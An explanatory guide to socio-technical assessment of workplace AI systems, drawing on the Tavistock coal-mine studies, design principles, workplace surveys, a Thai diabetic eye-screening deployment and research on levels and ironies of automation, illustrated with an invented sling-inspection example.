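# Socio-technical analysis of AI systems in the workplace

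## Why assess the whole work process and not only the tool

Socio-technical analysis assesses people and technology at work together, because each changes the other. An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. The assessor examines this software along with the tasks, pace, rules and relationships around it. The approach grew out of studies of British coal mines around 1950, and ergonomists, information systems designers and safety practitioners now use versions of it. They share the view that nobody can judge whether a tool is safe at work by testing only the tool.

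In an invented example, two depots inspect the fabric slings that cranes use to lift loads. Each depot checks 1,000 slings a month, of which 20 have damage that could make them fail. Both have bought the same AI system, which uses a photograph of each sling to label it "fit" or "withdraw". The system misses one damaged sling in 20, so at each depot it labels one damaged sling a month "fit".

At the first depot, the inspector has five minutes per sling, feels along the fabric before the screen shows the label, and can scrap any sling without asking. If this inspector catches nine in ten of the system's misses, about one damaged sling a year reaches a crane. At the second depot, the inspector has forty seconds per sling, sees the label first, and needs a supervisor's signature to scrap a sling labelled "fit". The delay lowers an hourly score. If this inspector catches only one in ten of the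 system's misses, almost eleven damaged slings a year reach a crane.

The supplier's test results would be the same for both depots, but the depots differ in the time allowed per sling, the order in which the inspector sees things, the inspector's authority to scrap slings, and the consequences of disagreeing with the system. Halving the system's misses would help, but the second depot would still send out more than four times as many damaged slings as the first depot does with the old version.

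### What happened in the coal mines

After the Second World War, Britain depended on coal, but its newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Output had not kept up with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence averaged 20 per cent, according to *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981). In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, published a study of what mechanised mining had done to the men at the coal face.

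Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team did every task involved in digging out a short stretch of coal. The "longwall" method put machines on one very long face and divided the work among three shifts. Men now worked far apart, each at a single task, and no team saw the whole job. *Sociotechnical Systems*, the podcast notes from Talking About Organizations, reports that Trist and Bamforth described higher efficiency but lower morale, blame between groups and growing resistance. The old teams had coordinated their own work, but supervisors now took over this role, and Trist recalls that supervision became coercive.

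Bamforth had also found miners in the Haighmoor seam, at his old colliery in South Yorkshire, using modern equipment in groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Accidents were infrequent and output was high. The regional coal board said self-managing groups could never work on a longwall. It feared that managers would lose control, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper.

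Work that uses the same technology can be organised in different ways. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. The 38 men on the "conventional" face worked in separate task groups, each group with its own pay. The 41 men on the "composite" face shared one pay note, rotated among tasks and shifts, and allocated the jobs themselves.

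| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Absence, all reasons (% of possible shifts) | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Absence after accidents (% of possible shifts) | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Work cycles behind schedule after the filling shift (%) | 69 | 5 |
| Output as % of the face's estimated potential | 78 | 95 |

On the conventional coal face, management paid the cuttermen by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the pullers, who moved the conveyor on the next shift. A quarter of all time at the face went on extra work that one group had made for another. On the composite face, the team itself had to deal with any mess it left for the next shift. Supervisors there administered seven pay items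 instead of 170 and spent more of their time on safety.

Trist and colleagues acknowledge that one pair of coal faces is weak evidence, and claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. The output figures also depend on their estimate of what each face could have produced, since the coal was thicker on one than on the other. Pay, rotation and self-management all changed together, so nobody can tell from this comparison which mattered most. The composite team had also chosen its own members, who may have been steadier men to begin with.

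A second comparison reduces that last doubt. On the face next to the composite one, another self-selected team worked under the same agreement with the same equipment, but the men mostly stuck to one task. Absence was 8 per cent on the composite face, where men rotated more, and 10 per cent on the other. When the work became heavier, absence rose only where men stuck to one task.

The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and negotiating full mechanisation, and it did not act on them. Self-managing groups in British mining nevertheless survived several changes of pay system and technology. According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, they disappeared only with full automation and the surveillance systems that came with it.

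### Designing the two parts together

The Tavistock researchers concluded that the technical and social parts of work should be designed together, so that neither gets its best result at the other's expense. This principle is called joint optimisation. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) describes it as giving the two parts equal weight whenever possible. The term sounds more exact than the idea is, since there is no formula behind it and no common scale for tons of coal and days of sickness. In practice, it rules out having engineers settle the technology first and managers then fit people around it.

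Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the idea into nine design principles in 1976. Several of them work just as well for assessing a system already in use. Designers should specify no more than is essential, because an inspector who must follow a fixed procedure at every step can't adapt when the photograph is blurred. The group that meets a problem should be able to deal with it on the spot, which at the second depot means scrapping a bad sling without a signature. Information should go first to the people who can act on it. If reports of failed slings go only to head office, the inspectors never learn what the system tends to miss. Workers also need more skills than a normal day calls for, or nobody can inspect a sling when the system is down. Management's conduct also has to fit what it asks for, because inspectors who are asked for careful checks but scored on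 speed will put speed first.

Cherns's last principle is that design never finishes, and a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, illustrates this. In the 1950s its weavers took up group working with great success, and the method spread through the company's loomsheds. Then training lapsed, and new middle managers arrived who knew little of how the method had started. Trist reports that the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to the old ways, while the automatic sheds kept the groups. An assessment done while the method was working well throughout the mill would have been correct at the time, but it would soon have been out of date for the non-automatic sheds.

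Chris Clegg, a British organisational psychologist, revised the principles in 2000. He stressed that design is systemic, so changing one part changes others, and that it always involves choices, including which tasks go to people and which to machines. Designers often make that choice early and without noticing. Clegg also asked for systems that are simple and make problems visible. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) applies his principles to an invented pizza restaurant that is considering replacing specialist staff and paper orders with all-round staff and tablets. The tablets speed up service and cut the wage bill. But the specialist cooks knew that pizza sells better on warm evenings and could prepare extra dough in time. All-round staff notice more kinds of problem but know less about each, and the service fails if the tablets do. Applying the principles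 reveals drawbacks that a comparison of ordering speeds would have missed, though it doesn't settle which option is better.

### The work system, on paper and in practice

An assessment should therefore cover the whole work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that together produce a piece of work. *Applying Sociotechnical Thinking in the Competitive, Agile, Lean, Data-Driven World* (Alter, 2018) divides a work system into nine elements, which make a usable checklist. Four are inside the system: the participants, their processes and activities, the information they use and the technologies. Customers and the products or services they receive are partly inside and partly outside it. Environment, infrastructure and strategies are mostly outside but affect what happens inside.

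Alter advises drawing the boundary around the smallest work system in which the problem appears. For the slings, that system extends beyond the inspection bench to the crane crews, who are the inspectors' customers and stand near the load.

Ergonomists also distinguish work as imagined, which procedures describe, from work as done, which people actually carry out. The two differed widely at the conventional coal face. On paper, each group did its own task in turn, and the colliery's managers commended the seam as very normal and well established. Trist and colleagues timed the men and found that the pullers spent 62 per cent of their face time on something other than their main task, much of it shovelling coal that the fillers had left behind. Shown the results, managers at first explained the face away as a special case. They did so in good faith, because performance had settled at that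 level over the years and had come to look natural.

An AI system can easily create the same gap. The procedure may require the inspector to examine the sling before consulting the label, while in practice everyone may have learned to keep up with the queue by reading only the label. An assessor who reads only the procedure will find nothing wrong, so the assessor also needs to watch the job on an ordinary busy day and ask the people who do it.

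### Hazard, risk and what to do about them

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a frayed sling. Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. The two depots have the same hazard but very different risks, which is the reason to assess the whole work process.

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of the design or management of work that can harm health through stress. The second depot's hourly score is one, and it can harm workers even if no sling ever fails. Such hazards matter a good deal with AI. *Cognitive automation* (Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues, 2022), a review for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, concluded that most of the safety and health implications of automating mental tasks are psychosocial, including fear of job loss and loss of autonomy. The review adds that this is not entirely surprising, given its focus on mental tasks. A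 review of factory robots would have more physical injuries to report.

A risk control is a measure that removes or reduces a risk. (Job control is something else: a worker's say over the method, order and pace of the job.) Safety practitioners rank risk controls in a hierarchy and start from the top:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by doing the assembly on the ground so that no lift is necessary.
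2. Substitution replaces it with something less dangerous, such as a type of sling that resists damage better.
3. Engineering controls build protection into the equipment or the place. A barrier that keeps people out from under the load is one, and so is a screen that withholds the AI system's label until the inspector has recorded a finding.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through staffing, rotation, training and rules.
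5. Personal protective equipment comes last. A helmet does little against a falling steel beam.

Measures rank higher when they depend less on each person doing the right thing every time. Some popular safeguards for AI rank low because they are administrative controls. These include a warning on the screen, a training course on the system's errors and a rule that a human must check every output. How well that rule works depends on how much time and authority the checker has. For the same reason, it is better to address psychosocial hazards by changing the workload than by teaching people to cope with it.

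### Is the idea too broad to use?

People in the field have complained that "socio-technical" may be too broad to guide an assessment if it covers everything about a workplace. Walker (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, warns that the term's meaning is often unclear and that it could become a buzzword. Alter quotes another researcher who says it has become "a banner under which many different concepts and design principles can flourish". Alter adds that joint optimisation requires a social system definite enough to optimise, which may not exist in a workplace where staff and contractors come and go.

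The field also aims to improve both the welfare of workers and the performance of the organisation, and these aims can conflict. Both improved on the Durham coal faces, but they may not elsewhere. A method designed to serve both gives little help when a manager has to choose between them.

Vague terms slowed a recent building project. *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that drives long screws into timber boards. Its engineers began with the technical design alone, as they had with earlier robots that worked without people. But this robot could not find its way around a dangerous building site unsupervised, so it needed human teammates, and the project brought in socio-technical researchers. Before they could get far, the engineers and researchers had to agree on what words such as "autonomy" and "joint optimisation"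 meant. The resulting team of people and robot placed screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers. However, nobody had consulted construction workers about the design, which is a strange omission for a socio-technical project and suggests that a project can adopt the vocabulary without adopting the practice.

The best way to defend socio-technical analysis is to make it specific. Alter's method does this by asking users to summarise the work system on one page and look for gaps in its performance. Hundreds of business students have used versions of it without a consultant, which is evidence that ordinary professionals can apply it, but not that it prevents injuries. Specific methods are also needed for workplace AI. CDC, the US public health agency, endorses joint optimisation in its advice on workplace AI, but acknowledges that very little detailed guidance exists on how to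 evaluate the risks.

Socio-technical analysis of an AI system in a workplace comes down to six questions. An assessor has to consider the answers together, because the right to scrap a sling is of little use to someone who has only forty seconds to inspect it.

- Who uses the system's output, and who else does it affect?
- With what autonomy do they work: how much does the machine do without anyone's approval, and how much do workers still decide for themselves?
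- At what pace, and does that leave time to check?
- With what power to object: can a worker question, refuse or override the output without paying for it?
- Answerable for what, and with what means of preventing the errors they answer for?
- With what effects on health, safety, skills and relations between people at work?

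## Who uses the system, and who else it affects

At the second sling depot, only the inspector looks at the AI system's label. But a supervisor decides whether to sign for a scrapped sling, someone in an office set the time for each inspection at forty seconds, and the crane crew stands near loads that could fall if a damaged sling gets through. An assessor who interviews only the inspector will miss most of the people who could make the slings safer, as well as the crane crew, who are most likely to get hurt.

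### Seven roles

Most people involved in an AI system at work hold at least one of seven roles. The question after each definition helps an assessor identify who holds that role.

- The operator uses the system's output to do a task. At the depots, this is the inspector. Who looks at the screen on each shift, and what do they do next?
- An affected worker is anyone whose tasks, pace, safety or evaluation depend on the system, whether or not they use it. The crane crew qualifies, and so does the storekeeper who must find replacements when the system rejects thirty slings in a morning. Whose work changes when the output changes?
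- The overseer has the job of watching the system and intervening when it errs. Who is it, by name, and when did they last intervene?
- The manager who sets targets and thresholds decides how fast people work and how cautious the system is. Who could change either of those this week?
- The maintainer cleans the camera, installs updates and repairs faults. Who noticed the last fault, and whom did they tell?
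- The buyer chose the system and agreed the contract. Did any operator try it first?
- The vendor supplies the system. On what slings, in what light and with what kind of user did the vendor test it?

Many systems calculate a score, such as an estimated chance of damage, and use a threshold to turn it into a label. If the threshold is 20 per cent, a sling that scores 15 per cent gets the label "fit", but if it is 10 per cent, the same sling gets "withdraw". With a lower threshold, fewer damaged slings get through but more good ones are scrapped. Managers may not know the threshold exists, because the vendor set it before delivery.

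The operator checks the system one sling at a time, while the overseer looks for patterns across hundreds of slings. Eye screening in England offers a good model of oversight. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes supported letting software do the first reading, provided that people assess every case with signs of disease and recheck a random tenth of the rest. Without that recheck, nobody would check any of the cases the software had passed.

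One person can hold several roles. The inspector at the second depot is both an operator and an affected worker, because the hourly score measures inspectors. In a small firm, the owner may have bought the system, set the pace and taken on the oversight, and so be responsible for noticing if their own purchase was a mistake. Small workplaces are common. *OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025), a survey for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), reports that 22 per cent of EU workers had jobs in workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

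A role can also appear to be filled when nobody is doing the job. The supervisor at the second depot looks like an overseer, but sees only the slings that the inspector wants to scrap against the system's advice. If both the system and the inspector pass a damaged sling, the supervisor never sees it. Many managers seem to recognise the problem. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveys managers whose firms use software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers. Their most common concern, raised by 28 per cent, was unclear accountability when the software gets a decision wrong. Nearly 90 per cent said their firm had at least one safeguard, most often guidelines, but a firm can evidently have guidelines without having decided who is responsible.

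### The intended user and the actual one

Vendors usually have in mind a trained user working under normal conditions, but the actual user may be someone else. Researchers at Temple University examined retinal photographs that clinics had taken for an AI system to read. Photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. The sites may have differed in their rooms and patients as well as in who took the photographs, but testing only in the eye clinics would have given the wrong idea of how well the system would work in primary care.

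Temporary staff may have arrived after the training day, so the assessor should ask the agency as well as the employer what training these workers had. They are also slightly more exposed to digital management. Belli and De Keulenaer found that 31 per cent of temporary employees had tasks, hours or shifts allocated automatically, compared with 27 per cent of permanent ones.

Night-shift workers use the same system as day-shift workers, but the person who oversees it may be asleep. An assessor can ask for an hourly usage log, visit at night, and ask the operator whom they would call at three in the morning.

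Novices have little to compare the system's output with. Asking them to judge a few slings with the screen off shows whether they could catch an error.

People working in a second language may understand the label but not the warning beneath it, so the assessor should ask them to explain the warning in their own words. They may have been reading it through a translation app, which is a second AI system that nobody has assessed.

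Workers also use AI tools without approval. An inspector who photographs a sling and asks a chatbot on a personal phone whether it looks safe is an operator, but this system has no overseer, nobody at the depot chose it for the purpose, and it won't appear on any purchase list. To learn about such use, the assessor should first get managers to agree that nobody will suffer for an honest answer. It is then better to ask workers what they do when they are stuck or running late than whether they use unapproved AI, because the safe answer to the direct question is no. The assessor should then find out what the approved tools fail to provide, since a ban alone may only teach people to hide their use of AI.

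### Tools for workers and tools for managing them

The sling system is a tool that a worker uses, whereas algorithmic management uses software to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate workers. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper for the International Labour Organization, makes the same distinction between AI that takes over workers' tasks and AI that takes over or assists with management.

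Algorithmic management systems inform "employers, managers, human resource services and sometimes workers", according to EU-OSHA's *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems*. When only the manager receives a worker's score, the manager is the operator, and the worker may never see the score or know that it exists. In a survey by the think tank FEPS, fewer than half of the respondents in Finland were satisfied with what their employer had told them about algorithmic management, and fewer than half felt able to influence decisions on its use.

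The same product can both help workers and monitor them. A screen that helps an inspector find damage can also record how long each inspection takes and send the times to a manager. An assessor should therefore list every output of the system, including reports and logs, and ask who receives each one and what they decide with it. The answers also matter for workers' health. The European Commission (2025) says that workers report largely positive experiences of AI tools, but that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress.

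### How common each one is

Three recent surveys give figures on digital technology at work. Belli and De Keulenaer's interviewers asked workers which technologies they used for their main job and whether, as far as they knew, their organisation used digital technology for various management purposes. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports on AIM-WORK, a survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. AIM-WORK covered 70,316 people in all EU states, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. For the OECD, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) telephoned mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States to ask whether their firms had any of 15 tools, ranging from software that allocates schedules to performance leaderboards.

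| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI by workers | Algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSH Pulse (Belli and De Keulenaer) | 25,688 EU workers, spring 2025 | 18% use AI software for their main job | 27% report automatic allocation of tasks, hours or shifts; 26% automated instructions; 25% digital supervision or monitoring |
| AIM-WORK (Joint Research Centre) | 70,316 people in the EU, 2024–2025 | 30% use AI to do their job | 24% have hours allocated automatically; 21% have tasks allocated automatically |
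| OECD employer survey (Milanez and colleagues) | 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, 2024 | No figure | 74% say their firm has at least one of the 15 tools |

The OECD figure is much higher, partly because it is a share of firms. A company that uses one tool on a few of its staff counts in full, even if the tool only records working time. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition. The rates also vary between countries, from 90 per cent in the United States to 79 per cent on average in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

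The two surveys of workers also produced different figures. In Poland, AIM-WORK found that 40 per cent of workers had tasks assigned automatically. OSH Pulse found only 21 per cent there, although its question also covered hours and shifts. Differences that large suggest that people understand "automatically" in different ways, so an assessor shouldn't use national figures to guess what happens in one workplace.

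All three surveys count a simple program that fills a rota by fixed rules as algorithmic management, so their figures for it don't isolate AI. The figures for AI use also don't show how much of that use is unapproved. In OSH Pulse, for example, a worker could truthfully report either an approved inspection system or a chatbot on a private phone under the same heading.

The surveys are more useful for deciding where to look first. The Joint Research Centre found that automated direction of work was most common in transport and also common in health and manufacturing. Automated evaluation was most common among clerical workers. Translation was the second most frequent use of AI at work, after writing, so it is worth asking about wherever people don't share a first language.

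### Eye screening in Thailand

A well-known study of an AI system in Thai clinics shows how much an accuracy test can leave out. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works best if someone spots the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry wanted to screen at least 60 per cent of these patients a year but was screening fewer than half.

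*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. They typically waited another week or two for the results. Most nurses felt able to recognise a diseased eye but not to grade the disease. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

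Google had an algorithm that seemed to fit the need. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on stored photographs from the Thai screening programme. It detected 97 per cent of the images with disease serious enough for referral, compared with 74 per cent for the programme's own graders, but raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers corrected for the way they had checked the answers, the detection rates were 86 per cent for the algorithm and 61 per cent for the graders.

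Those scores excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, about 15 per cent, which were not clear enough for the algorithm, the human grader or both to grade. The researchers acknowledged that this might have inflated the algorithm's scores. In a clinic, each of those photographs would have belonged to a patient waiting for a result.

Google's researchers then took the system to 11 clinics, where they watched nurses use it and interviewed them over eight months. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses retook photographs or tried to edit them, and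 grew frustrated when they could see no disease in an eye the system had not graded. The system also needed an internet connection, which was slow in several clinics. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Several of the nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. They hoped to use the system's results as proof, a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. The system did help some of them. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

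Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, blames the rejections on training with high-quality images, and argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights if the developers had involved them earlier. The second point is more useful to an assessor. The 2019 test had used real Thai photographs, so the developers already had evidence that many would be ungradable, but they still had to learn what a rejection meant for the nurse and the patient. Okolo also notes that the team did fieldwork before and after installing the system, so even an early visit may not reveal everything.

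Nurses operated the system, but its built-in quality threshold overrode their judgement of which photographs were good enough, and a rejection led straight to a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team remedied this partly by changing roles, so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This reduced needless journeys without a change to the algorithm.

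The system had bigger problems than its accuracy. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for the specialists who reread the images. Even so, they concluded that anyone introducing such a system widely must take workflow and local conditions into account.

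### A role table to fill in

An assessor can record the roles in a table, with a row for each role and columns for the information its holder receives, their powers, and their exposure, meaning the harm they could suffer if the system errs or the work around it goes badly. It is best to complete a separate table for each shift by interviewing the people in those roles, and to write "nobody" where a role is empty. Roles with serious exposure but little information or power need attention first. The example below covers the day shift at the invented second depot, where the crane crew has the greatest exposure but receives no information from the system.

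| Role and holder | Information received | Powers | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: inspector | Photograph and label, before handling the sling | Can scrap a sling labelled "withdraw"; needs a signature if the label is "fit" | Time pressure; a lower hourly score after disagreeing |
| Affected workers: crane crew | None from the system | Can refuse a sling if they notice damage | Injury from a falling load |
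| Overseer: nobody (the supervisor only signs) | Only the slings that the inspector disputes | Can approve scrapping; cannot change the system | Interruptions; possible blame after an accident |
| Manager who sets targets and thresholds: depot manager | Hourly scores | Can change the forty seconds; does not know who set the threshold | Pressure to meet output targets |
| Maintainer: vendor's technician | Faults that the depot reports | Can adjust the camera and install updates | Little |
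| Buyer: head office | Vendor's test results; reports of failed slings | Can renegotiate or end the contract | Cost of accidents and replacements |
| Vendor: software supplier | Complaints that head office passes on | Can change the threshold and retrain the system | Loss of the contract |

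## How much the machine decides and how much the worker decides

The inspector at the second depot can't scrap a sling labelled "fit" without a signature. That limit comes from a depot rule and another comes from the software, but people would describe either as a matter of "autonomy". The word can mean job control (the worker's say over the method, order and pace of the job) or machine autonomy (how much of a task the system does without a person's action or approval).

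Four cases show that how much the machine decides and how much the worker decides can vary independently. The machine can decide more without the worker deciding less.

- Low machine autonomy, low job control: a headset tells a warehouse picker where to go. The picker confirms arrival, hears what to take, confirms again and hears the next location. The headset can't move a single box, yet the picker decides almost nothing. Bérastégui (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in Industry 4.0*, notes that these "voice picking" systems typically don't use AI at all.
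- Low machine autonomy, high job control: a safety officer asks a chatbot for help with the wording of a notice, keeps half of it and finishes the job after lunch.
- High machine autonomy, high job control: a software developer describes a program to an AI system, leaves it to write and test the code for an hour, and chooses what to do in the meantime.
- High machine autonomy, low job control: robots bring shelves to a worker, who stands at a fixed station and takes items out as fast as the shelves arrive. Bérastégui cites an investigation of Amazon's robotic warehouses, where the rate of grabbing and scanning rose from 100 to 400 operations an hour.

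Vendors who promise that a human stays in control can mean different kinds of control. One kind is confirming every step, as the picker with the headset does.

Survey evidence also suggests that the two kinds of autonomy are separate. In a German survey that Bérastégui describes, workers who received instructions from technology more often had less say over their speed, methods and amount of work, and they repeated the same steps more often. The survey can't show that the technology caused this, since firms may install such systems where jobs are already tightly controlled. Another survey found that computers had little influence over workers in Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where people use them often, but a disproportionate influence in Romania, where people use them less. The researcher behind it suggests that stronger industrial relations institutions protect workers in the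 first three countries.

Workers can also regain job control after a system is introduced. In one bank, an algorithm selected which customers advisers should contact and what to offer them, and sent managers reports of the advisers' actions. The advisers felt that it undermined their expertise. Over time they rebuilt the job around knowing each customer's needs and life plans, and regained their autonomy. Bérastégui stresses that this happened only because managers supported it. Rosen and colleagues describe workers losing control: delivery drivers who once planned their own routes now follow routes set by an algorithm, and carers who once assessed patients may end up responding to alerts.

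### Four functions, automated to different degrees

The headset also shows why a single rating of machine autonomy isn't enough. It plans the whole route but does none of the lifting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each one to a different degree.

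The degrees come from a ladder of automation for decisions that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described in 1978. On a low rung, the computer offers a person several options. Higher up, it goes ahead with one unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts alone. The 2000 model applies a separate ladder to each of the four functions. A hospital might use software to draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. It could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment entirely to the doctor.

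The sling system at the second depot looks like this:

| Function | What the system does | What people do | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Records a photograph | The inspector handles the sling, if there is time | Medium |
| Analysing it | Looks for damage in the photograph | The inspector may form a separate opinion | High |
| Choosing | Labels the sling "fit" or "withdraw" | The inspector needs a signature to overrule "fit" | High for "fit" labels |
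| Acting | Nothing | The inspector scraps the sling or sends it out | None |

At the first depot, the entry for choosing would be lower because the label there is only advice, even though the software is identical. A manager can therefore raise the degree of automation by writing a rule, which an assessor won't find in the vendor's documents.

One weakness of the table is that it treats the four functions as separate. At the second depot, the inspector sees the label before touching the sling, so the machine's analysis can affect how carefully the inspector looks. If the inspector handled the sling before seeing the label, the work would change a good deal, but every cell in the table could stay the same.

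Critics also object more generally that a ladder from manual to automatic suggests that more automation must mean less human control, and that it leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, argue that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some doubts about its use in design.

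The model works well as an inventory of what a product does, although the critics are right that it describes teamwork poorly. Two vendors may both sell "AI-assisted inspection" when one product circles a suspicious patch on a photograph and the other decides whether the sling passes. An assessor can use the four functions to see that difference in a minute or two, and to notice when a software update has moved a product from analysing to choosing.

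### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the work left over after automation often doesn't make a sensible job for a person. An analyst who lists only what the machine does can miss this. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but the reasoning applies wherever an employer keeps a person in reserve in case the machine fails.

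A designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove them from the work. But designers make mistakes too, and their errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. They also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen to suit a person.

The tasks left to the worker usually include taking over when the automation fails. This takes practice, which workers no longer get once the automation does the routine work. Even an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill at the controls. Workers also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than a normal day does.

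The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

The other leftover task is watching for failures. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect failures, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

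The sling system misses one damaged sling a month. At forty seconds a sling, the inspector at the second depot handles one of these missed slings about once every eleven hours of inspecting. Handling slings is more active than watching dials, but an inspector who has begun to rely on the label is doing something close to the job Bainbridge describes.

Bainbridge also writes that a person asked to check the computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more information, so the person can judge only whether its answer looks acceptable, not whether it is correct.

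The final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most expensive operator training, because its operators step in least often and so get the least practice. Teaching them to follow procedures won't be enough, since they are there to handle situations the procedures don't cover.

Bainbridge also suggests remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists. This last remedy is hard to apply to current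 AI systems, because few users could follow how they work even if they ran more slowly.

Adding a computer can also save no work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, though switching to manual also gave the operators practice they would need in an emergency.

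### What happens when the automation fails

*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument. By 2014 there were enough experiments to test part of it, and a group of psychologists combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The prediction was that more automation would improve results while it worked and make them worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised this with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall", in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

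Few of the original studies had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by result, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

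| Result | Studies | Average score as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the process and the automation are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and the evidence is strongest for the benefit in normal operation. The finding on workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores show only the direction of an effect, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed 34 per cent worse.

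The trade-off looked sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, the score was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and acting if a return to manual work is a serious concern. This advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six studies appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

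Most participants were students. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and the tasks were simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness went up with more automation, and neither workload nor performance during a failure changed as predicted.

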